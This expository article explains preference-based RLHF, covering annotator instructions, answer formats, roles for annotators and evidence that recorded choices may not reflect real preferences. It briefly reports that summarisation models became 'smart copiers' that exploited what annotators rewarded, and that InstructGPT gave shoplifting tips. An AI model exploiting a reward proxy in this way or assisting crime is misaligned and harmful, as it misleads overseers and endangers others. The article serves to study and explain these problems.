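# Preference-based RLHF: what it means for one model output to be better than another

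## How human comparisons are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People read two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they think is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and scores any new response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that get high scores. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI described the method as crucial to the success of the first ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems with checkable answers.

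The method is appealing mainly because no one has to write a formula for "better". The definition has to come from human choices between outputs instead, and people dispute whether those choices can provide it.

### From continuing a text to answering a request

Before using human comparisons, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result, called a pretrained model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through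 RLHF and other later training, responded with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

Making the model bigger does not close this gap, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

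The text a user submits is the prompt, and the text the model produces is the response. For a given prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, the response receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the policy to make highly rewarded responses more probable.

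Suppose a user writes that a friend has shown them a weak business plan and they don't know what to tell her. The model produces three responses. Response A is short and blunt, advising the user to tell her the plan won't work as it stands and to name its biggest flaw. Response B is long and gentle. It opens with the friend's courage, finds several things to praise, suggests some phrasings, and gets to the weakness in the fourth paragraph. Response C asks, before giving any advice, whether the friend wants to know if she should go ahead at all or how to improve a plan she has already committed to. A sensible person might choose any of the three, and no outside test shows which is correct. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* makes the same point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. The question of which poem is better has no factual answer, unlike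 the question "Who is the president of the United States?"

### The steps of training

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and took most of its prompts from customers who were trying earlier versions of the model.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. The developers trained the pretrained model to reproduce responses that the contractors had written by hand for about 13,000 prompts. Given the business-plan prompt, a contractor would write one answer, perhaps like B, and training would make that answer more likely, token by token.

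Imitation teaches a model to answer instead of ramble, but it teaches quality poorly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons. The training objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the human examples, including the bad ones. Lambert adds that imitation never shows a model which responses to avoid.

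The fine-tuned model generates several responses to each prompt, and a human annotator ranks them. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. If an annotator ranks C first, then A, then B, the ranking yields three comparisons: C over A, C over B, and A over B. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that developers often record only which response in each pair was chosen and which was rejected, not how large the gap was, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

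The reward model learns from these pairs. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of a next-token prediction. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The formula used in training, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

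The last step is reinforcement learning, in which no annotator judges the responses. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise that score minus a penalty, which grows as the policy moves further from the model it started as. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The developer can then collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat the process. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, but most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

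Training uses a reward model because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which the policy generated two million responses during training, while people provided at most 60,000 judgments. For nearly all responses, then, the score is an estimate of how annotators would have judged them.

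### Why people compare

Developers would not need annotators if they could write a formula for a good response. Summarisation researchers had a rough formula, ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched annotators' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from their supervised model. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, ROUGE matched them about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62 per cent of the time.

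Good examples require someone who can produce them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. It is hard to steer a simulated robot with an inhuman body through a backflip by hand, but easy to say which of two short clips looks more like one. From 900 such judgments, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again.

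The argument applies less cleanly to text. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert holds that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. That is plausible for a proof or a long report, but for the business-plan prompt, judging may well be harder than writing. Most annotators could write response A in a minute, but would find it harder to decide whether it beats C. There is also no clean experiment that shows how much comparisons add. Stiennon and colleagues trained models whose summaries beat the human-written ones, but those came from Reddit users summarising their own posts, and the team could not afford to collect an equal quantity of careful demonstrations and train a model on them for comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from paying for attentive human work of any kind.

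The case for asking people to compare outputs rather than score them is stronger, though it too comes mostly from researchers' experience. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but two good annotators often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as people adjusted to the model's changing output. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing than when scoring.

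### From simulated robots to chat assistants

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled learning from human ratings and rankings up to modern deep learning, which they describe as their contribution to a long line of earlier work. Their annotators compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. Annotators could also call a tie or say they were unable to compare the clips, and the researchers left out the pairs that annotators couldn't compare. With 700 comparisons, the system performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent, and in one of them, Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

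In all these benchmark tasks, the researchers had an official reward that they could hide from the system and use afterwards to check its work. Language has no such reward. Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the method to a pretrained language model (a version of GPT-2), state that their questions to annotators had no unambiguous right answer. When they picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. This ambiguity did little harm on simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time when the aim was cheerfulness and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

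Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 judgments, the models had become "smart copiers", as the paper calls them. They copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Annotators still preferred the results to human-written summaries, by 96 to 4 on Reddit and 84 to 16 on news. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The paper concludes that the annotators had judged a different quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

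Stiennon and colleagues responded with closer supervision. They gave annotators detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and monitored agreement throughout. Annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). Using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, the team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. Part of the advantage was due to length, but people still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length.

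InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any instruction. Annotators preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Annotators who had contributed no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Because annotator approval was both the training target and the main measure of success, results on other measures deserve more weight than they usually get. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. On tasks where the response should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.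 They found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

The algorithms in the last step of RLHF come from fields where the goal was usually clear. Lambert and colleagues trace how the goal changed as the algorithms reached RLHF, and distinguish costs, rewards and preferences. A cost is a measurable quantity in a physical task, such as the energy a machine consumes, and engineers often know roughly what the best achievable value is. A reward, a term from the study of animal conditioning, is a signal to maximise, like the points in a game. A post on the blog Interconnects notes that multiplying a cost by minus one turns it into a reward, and that both should return the same value whenever the same action recurs in the same situation. A person's preference, by contrast, changes over time, with the way a screen lays out the options, and with the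 number of examples the person has already judged.

In the paper's phrase, RLHF "presupposes the convergence" of the three. Lambert argues more bluntly in his lecture that the method implicitly treats them as interchangeable, and so uses reinforcement learning's optimisers without their guarantees. An engineer can measure how far a robot arm missed its target, but there is no comparable measure of how far a response fell short. The same annotator may also prefer response B in the morning and response A after an afternoon of reading long, gentle answers.

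Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, they can be represented by a utility function, which assigns each option a single number. Among other things, the axioms require that the preferences cover every pair of options and never run in a circle. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. His lecture supports this more with general reasons, such as that preferences drift and depend on framing, than with data on annotators at work, so his claim is better read as a challenge than as an empirical finding.

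A finished reward model is a fixed function that returns the same score for the same prompt and response every time, so PPO gets the kind of signal it was designed for. If something has gone wrong, it is in the earlier assumption that this stable score represents something comparably stable in people. Christiano and colleagues stated that assumption openly as a conditional, writing that if a reward function generates a person's preferences, the system should earn a high total reward under that function. Where they had no such function, they judged the system's behavior themselves. Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have aligned their model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and explicitly not with human values in general.

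### What has to hold for "preferred" to mean "better"

Lambert and colleagues list ten premises of RLHF, four of which they find stated in theory and six of which they think practitioners take for granted. Many overlap, and the ones that matter most for the word "better" combine into six, listed below in the order in which a judgment passes through the pipeline.

1. Annotators hold preferences. Someone who has to choose among A, B and C has a view of them, and does not make one up because the form demands an answer.
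2. The task records those preferences. The pick reflects the annotator's view, and not haste or the order of the responses on the screen.
3. One number can represent them. C may be better at finding out what the friend needs and A better for a user with two minutes to spare, yet the score has to put both on a single line.
4. Different people's preferences can be combined. If half the annotators want bluntness and half want tact, some way of merging their picks is fair to both, or at least defensible to the half that loses.
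5. A higher score still means a better response once the policy has trained to raise it. The annotators judged A, B and C. They did not judge whatever the policy comes up with after many thousands of updates in search of a higher number.
6. Preference is the right standard in the first place. A developer could record perfectly which response people like best and still not know which one would do the user, or the friend with the business plan, the most good.

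## What annotators are asked to judge, and on whose behalf

Before an annotator compares response A with response B, the developer has already settled much of what "better" will mean by writing the instructions, deciding which applicants to hire, and designing the screen, including whether it has a button for "about the same". An annotator who prefers B, a long and gentle reply about a friend's business plan, may well choose A if her employer has told her to mark down rambling answers.

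Four projects published enough about these decisions to be compared. Two are InstructGPT and the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues. The third is a general chat assistant that the AI company Anthropic built and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The fourth is Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Sparrow and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022).

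| Project | Criterion | Who judges | How the developer chose them | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Which summary better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it | Freelancers from Upwork and workers from two labelling services | Paid training, then a minimum speed and a minimum agreement with the researchers | One of two summaries, on a nine-point scale of confidence |
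| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Helpful, truthful and harmless, with an order of priority | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Screening test: agreement with researchers, answers to sensitive prompts, self-assessment | Ranking of four to nine responses with ties allowed, plus a quality rating from 1 to 7 |
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | The more helpful and honest response; in a separate task, the more harmful one | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Upwork freelancers | Mainly spot checks of how well they wrote | One of two responses, with strength of preference |
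| Sparrow (Glaese and colleagues) | The best way to continue the dialogue; in a separate task, whether the model broke a given rule | Paid participants | Tutorial and comprehension checks | Best of several responses; rule followed or broken |

The summarisation team was the most explicit that its own view counted. It wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators because the researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves. The instruction sheet listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, concision and matching its style. It gave no rule for weighing one quality against another, which annotators were expected to learn through practice and the researchers' feedback. During paid training, they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers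 had chosen, and why.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. Workers wrote their own messages to the model and chose between two replies at each turn, so the annotator was also the user. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from customers the annotators never met. Anthropic's team picked its regular workers for writing well and holding interesting conversations, guessing that such people would also be good judges of responses. Its data gave this guess little support. How well workers reviewed other people's conversations matched poorly with how the researchers rated the workers' own, though the team considered all its quality measures noisy.

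DeepMind's team asked participants for two kinds of judgment. In one task, they picked the reply they thought best overall. In the other, each participant saw one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The team wrote 23 short rules to cover everything it wanted to forbid or require. They included not making threatening statements, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In writing them, the team drew on published classifications of harmful language and asked an in-house lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice.

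### Which quality wins in a conflict

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses for its annotators. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, asks for clarification if the request is too confusing, and does not ramble. A truthful response is accurate and does not mislead, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise. A harmless response does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people's wellbeing depends on. Bad real-world advice counts as harm, so a response to the business-plan prompt can be harmful as well as unhelpful.

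When these qualities conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. Annotators should rank the more helpful response higher only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. If two responses are about equally helpful but fail in different ways, annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or call a tie if that is unclear. For borderline cases, OpenAI's rule of thumb was to ask which response you would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help you with the task.

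During training, the order was reversed: the annotators whose rankings trained the reward model put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. In an example OpenAI published, InstructGPT was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and gave a paragraph of practical tips. OpenAI attributed this to the priority on helpfulness in its training data. An annotator using the evaluation sheet would have had to count the reply as harmful because it promotes illegal activity.

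So InstructGPT's wins over GPT-3 do not show how well training achieved its aim, because the judges applied a different standard. The change probably made little difference for most prompts, since annotators marked only about 7 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. But where the qualities conflict, OpenAI evaluated the model using a different meaning of "better" from the one it was trained on.

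Harm was also hard to judge from the text alone. OpenAI at first asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. Annotators instead looked for visible signs, such as violent content or language unfit for a customer assistant.

### What each answer format keeps and discards

If an annotator only picks A over B, the developer cannot tell how much better she thought A was, why she preferred it, or whether she thought both were poor.

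Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank responses to speed up collection, since a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2) from the same reading. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training pairs and did worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this. A ranking also imposes consistency, because it cannot record that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as three separate comparisons can.

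Graded scales record a degree as well as a choice, but similar-looking scales can measure different things. The nine-point scale in the summarisation study measured how confident the annotator was that one summary was better, while Anthropic's scale measured how strongly the annotator preferred one response to the other. An annotator can be certain that A is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better. Neither study trained its reward model on these grades. Stiennon and colleagues trained only on which summary won, and used confidence to select cleaner examples for choosing among reward models. Bai and colleagues gave the same weight to every comparison they kept.

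Most ties are also left out of training. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties. Anthropic told workers to press a button near the middle if two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, and it left choices at the weakest setting out of its data. This keeps the model from training on arbitrary choices between two bad replies, but it also discards the information that both were bad. Weak choices may be worth keeping. In the summarisation study, the reward model learned less from low-confidence comparisons than from confident ones, but it was still more accurate when they were included.

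A thumbs up or down applies to one response at a time. Glaese and colleagues note that BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, collected yes-or-no feedback on each turn together with suggestions for a better reply. With this format an annotator can reject both A and B, which a forced choice does not allow. But if she approves of both, the developer cannot tell which she likes more, and a lenient annotator's approval means less than a strict one's. Sparrow's rule question also has annotators judge the model's conduct by itself, but their answers identify the fault, so a developer who learns that the model gave financial advice knows what to fix.

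Late in its project, Anthropic also let Upwork freelancers rewrite a reply, and it recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. This format avoids forcing a choice between two bad replies, but it assumes that every edit is an improvement.

These accounts are now four or more years old. Coyne (2026) surveys the field in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, but his examples of annotation at companies still come from papers published between 2019 and 2022. He finds that technical reports often give only partial justification for their design choices, or none. He also describes a major trend towards having a language model do the ranking, which is much cheaper than paying people. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about whether companies still hire, instruct and record as they did in 2022.

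### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne distinguishes three things a developer may want from someone asked to choose between A and B, and argues that developers seldom make clear which one they want.

On what he calls the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. An annotator should choose the output she thinks the designers would choose. If they review her choice and disagree with it, they have no reason to let it stand.

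On the evidence model, an annotator's choice is independent evidence, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. The choice may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a word offensive.

On the authority model, annotators decide the matter. Their choice gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think the choice is mistaken. No single annotator has this authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent to be bound by its choices. He compares such a group to a small legislature. One objection is that the designers hire the annotators and write the questions, so any authority the annotators have depends on the designers. Coyne replies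 that governments also set up agencies that act independently of them or even supervise them, but this comparison works only if the company does not interfere with the results.

Each role calls for a different way of running the project.

| Role | Whom to select | Typical question | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other annotators | A single verdict; disagreement is noise |
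| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither the designers' answers nor agreement is a fair test | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither is a fair test | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

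The reasons behind the table mostly concern what disagreement between annotators means. If there is one right answer, two annotators who disagree cannot both be right, and a majority of reasonably reliable, independent judges is more likely to be right than a single judge. If the aim is to find out what a divided public thinks, a 60–40 split is the finding, and recording only the majority's preference discards it. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense for extension but defeats the purpose of authority.

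Coyne rules out combining extension with authority, because training annotators to match the designers removes the independence on which their authority would rest. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it tends to be right and because of how its members were chosen. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but not when the designers want to track an outside standard, such as what a community finds offensive. In that case, annotators serve the designers best by being good at detecting it.

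### How well the roles fit the four projects

Coyne classes the summarisation study and InstructGPT as extension, and Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow as evidence. He places none of the four under authority, and it would be hard to, because none of them drew a random sample of the public. Of the 21 summarisation annotators who answered a survey, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino. About three quarters of InstructGPT's 19 respondents were under 35, and over 80 per cent of the 115 workers in Anthropic's general pool described themselves as white.

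Coyne also describes three ways in which a project can go wrong by confusing the roles. In self-defeat, design choices work against one another. In fragmentation, vague instructions leave each annotator to guess her role, so the data mix honest personal opinions with attempts to please the designers. In misattribution, the developer's public account does not match what it did. Coyne takes misattribution most seriously, because a company could appear to shed responsibility for any harm by claiming that independent people had made choices it actually controlled.

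The summarisation study fits its label well, because the researchers set the standard, taught it to the annotators and dismissed those who performed worst. But the researchers often disagreed with one another, so "the designers' judgment" was less definite than the role requires. Leaving out the work of annotators with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model, although the team had already screened these annotators.

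The case of InstructGPT is less clear. Coyne relies on OpenAI's statement that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. But OpenAI said it was also aligning the model to the annotators' preferences and, implicitly, to its customers'. Coyne considers the hiring test self-defeating because applicants had to say which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for. He thinks this belongs to evidence and clashes with extension. Yet Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which looks like the exception that Coyne himself allows. The odd part of the test is that applicants also had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, as if the researchers already knew what every group would find offensive.

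Coyne bases his charge of fragmentation against InstructGPT on a single sentence telling annotators to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The sentence is vague on its own, but the document it came from defined all three words and ranked them. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, although they may still have understood them differently. A milder version of Coyne's complaint does hold, because the document changes its point of view as it goes. Annotators had to consider what the user intended, then what might harm an end user, and finally what they themselves would like to get from a customer assistant. Coyne also suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators disagree, but this has not been tested.

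The label fits Anthropic's assistant worst. Coyne applies it because Anthropic let workers interpret the terms for themselves and did not filter for agreement. He counts the chat channel in which staff discussed hard cases with workers as a minor case of self-defeat, but he does not discuss the instructions, which go much further. Anthropic gave workers sample replies marked as great, good or terrible. It classed a reply that invents the price of a flight as terrible and told workers never to reward one. It also told them that the model should help as a friend or an expert would, be polite, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. These instructions state fairly fully what Anthropic wanted, so the project contains a good deal of extension, and its claim not to define "helpful" is closer to misattribution than to self-defeat. The case is mild, since Bai and colleagues qualified the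 claim with "for the most part" and printed excerpts from the instructions in the same paper.

Workers did not always follow written instructions. Anthropic warned workers to be very suspicious of web links because the model often made them up, but the paper reports that workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work.

Coyne classifies Sparrow as a case of evidence because whether a reply breaks a rule sounds like an objective matter. But the designers wrote the rules, so someone who checks a reply against "Do not offer financial advice" is doing much the same job as someone who asks which reply best fits company policy, which is Coyne's own example of extension. Glaese and colleagues say their rules on correctness cover false statements that annotators might not otherwise penalise, such as a claim to have a body. In those rules, the designers were correcting for the annotators'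 judgment in advance. The overall choice between replies was a different task, because participants picked the one they thought best.

The roles therefore describe single questions better than whole projects. This is a problem for Coyne's classification, but it supports his main recommendation.

### Separate pipelines for separate qualities

Coyne advises developers to break "better" into parts and to collect judgments on each part separately, with its own annotators, instructions and checks. People who know the subject should judge factual accuracy. Offensiveness depends on community standards, so a representative sample of people should judge it. For style he favours extension, because a company may decide how its own product talks. He argues that a representative body with real authority should decide whether a model takes sides in a political controversy, because reasonable people disagree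 and the answer affects everyone.

Projects in 2022 had already separated some of these judgments. Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model trained on both sets could handle both. In the harmlessness task, workers chose the worse reply at each turn in order to explore bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues came to think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers mostly choose the better reply. Separate collection can thus create problems when the tasks are designed differently. Sparrow's results were more encouraging. After it was trained on both overall choices and rule judgments, annotators preferred it to versions without this training, and it broke the targeted rule in only 8 per cent of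 the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

Separate pipelines cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne answers that any single score already contains such a weighting, usually hidden, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting should come from designers, evidence or representatives. The first point is right, but the second only moves the problem, since someone must still choose who sets the weights, and in practice the company will make that choice.

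### A or B?

Suppose an annotator has to choose between the blunt A and the gentle B. Under extension, she looks for the developer's view. In its instructions, OpenAI warned against long and rambling answers, which favours A. Anthropic told its workers that a difficult personal situation may call for empathy, and that a practical request may call for a concise reply. The business-plan prompt involves both, so she would have to ask the staff in the chat channel, and their answer would decide the choice.

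If her choice is evidence about a fact, she is judging which reply would help, which depends on whether the friend would take in the warning and whether the friendship would survive it. People who have run a small business or advised those who do could judge this better than someone who writes well. If her choice is evidence about what users want, her view is only one response in a poll, and a developer that found users evenly split should not train the model as though they all wanted A. On the authority view, a representative group would decide how frank an assistant ought to be in such cases, and the company would have to follow the decision even if it expected customers to prefer B.

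Coyne would let the company decide on tone and have people with relevant knowledge judge the quality of the advice, but this division only partly helps here. B does not reach the plan's main weakness until its fourth paragraph, so a user who stops reading before then never gets the advice. Tone and substance are hard to separate in a reply like that, and one annotator will probably judge both. The reward model receives her choice in the same form whichever role she thinks she has.

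## Whether a recorded choice reflects a real preference

An annotator who must choose between two responses may click one at random, and that click looks the same in the dataset as one made with conviction. Suppose she picks the blunt response A over the gentle response B as advice for someone whose friend has a weak business plan. The developer takes her click to mean that she thinks A is the better way to advise this person, though she may have had no preference.

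Psychologists who design tests call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as an annotator's preference, a construct. An indicator is something observable that stands in for it, such as her click. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the indicator captures the construct. An annotator who always clicks the response on the left will repeat every choice if the responses come back in the same positions, so her choices are perfectly reliable but give no evidence of what she prefers.

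Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that researchers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers but have done very little to check whether those answers are preferences at all. They accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. The business-plan prompt is closer to these than to a question with an obvious best answer.

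### Three ways a choice can mislead

Survey researchers were the first to find that people sometimes report opinions they don't have. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people do so on questions they have never thought about. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results sharply. A forced choice between A and B has no such option, and a tie button is a poor substitute because it records a judgment that the two are equally good.

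In other cases the annotator does weigh something, but she builds her preference while answering. Paul Slovic made the general case for this in a 1995 article on the construction of preference. The classic evidence is a gambling experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, in which people chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. A settled ranking of the two bets could not produce both answers. One explanation is that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. An annotator might notice B's padding one day and its kindness another. Lambert notes that some behavioural economists go further and doubt that preferences exist, except as a researcher's tool for capturing habits, norms and a sense of duty.

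Constructed preferences can still be useful. An annotator who would choose A in three out of four contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can defensibly train on it. They object to doing the same with answers that reflect no view, or with answers that depend on wording or screen position, which a model should not learn.

The third failure occurs when annotators interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each may have a firm preference, but they are judging different qualities. A developer may conclude from their disagreement that they want different things from an assistant, when they might have agreed if the instructions had defined "helpful".

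Asking annotators the same question twice will not reveal how they interpret it. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" will probably read it that way next week too and choose the same response. Annotators can therefore be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They may have had different ideas of what counts as similar in meaning, although the figures alone cannot prove it. To find out, a developer has to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or test whether groups that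 otherwise judge alike differ on particular items.

### Different scores from the same annotator

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets to see how often annotators contradict themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more widely used preference datasets were unsuitable because they rarely record the same person judging the same response twice.

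The researchers used software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs that the same annotator had scored and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within an annotator's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9 per cent), compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

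The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. A robustness check in the same paper, also at a threshold of 0.9, found 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. The paper does not explain how the 683 pairs were chosen from this larger set. It also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs and that the average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. Both numbers fit the larger set much better than the 683 pairs, four fifths of which have gaps under 15 points.

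A more basic problem is that the software matched prompts but not responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, the annotator gave different scores to different responses, which is what someone with a preference should do.

PluriHarms is a similar case. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that in four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other. One of the four asked how to win a child's trust online, with a child under 12 in one version and a teenager of 14 to 16 in the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators' scores on these four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction about 106 times, and all of these count towards the 240 inconsistencies. (The main text defines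 the categories differently, but its definitions would put more than 240 pairs over the 15-point line.) If those 106 or so are not counted as inconsistencies, the rate falls from 36 to about 20 per cent.

### Forty-four repeated responses

Cleaner evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one annotator scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. The researchers sorted the cases by hand, considering the type of content, the response's quality, the pattern of the scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such a response.

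| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the response | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

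The table includes only cases where the scores disagreed, so the paper acknowledges that it cannot show how common each type is overall, and 57 per cent is not the share of all annotations that are non-attitudes. The annotators' reliability cannot be worked out either, because the number of identical responses that received nearly the same score both times is missing.

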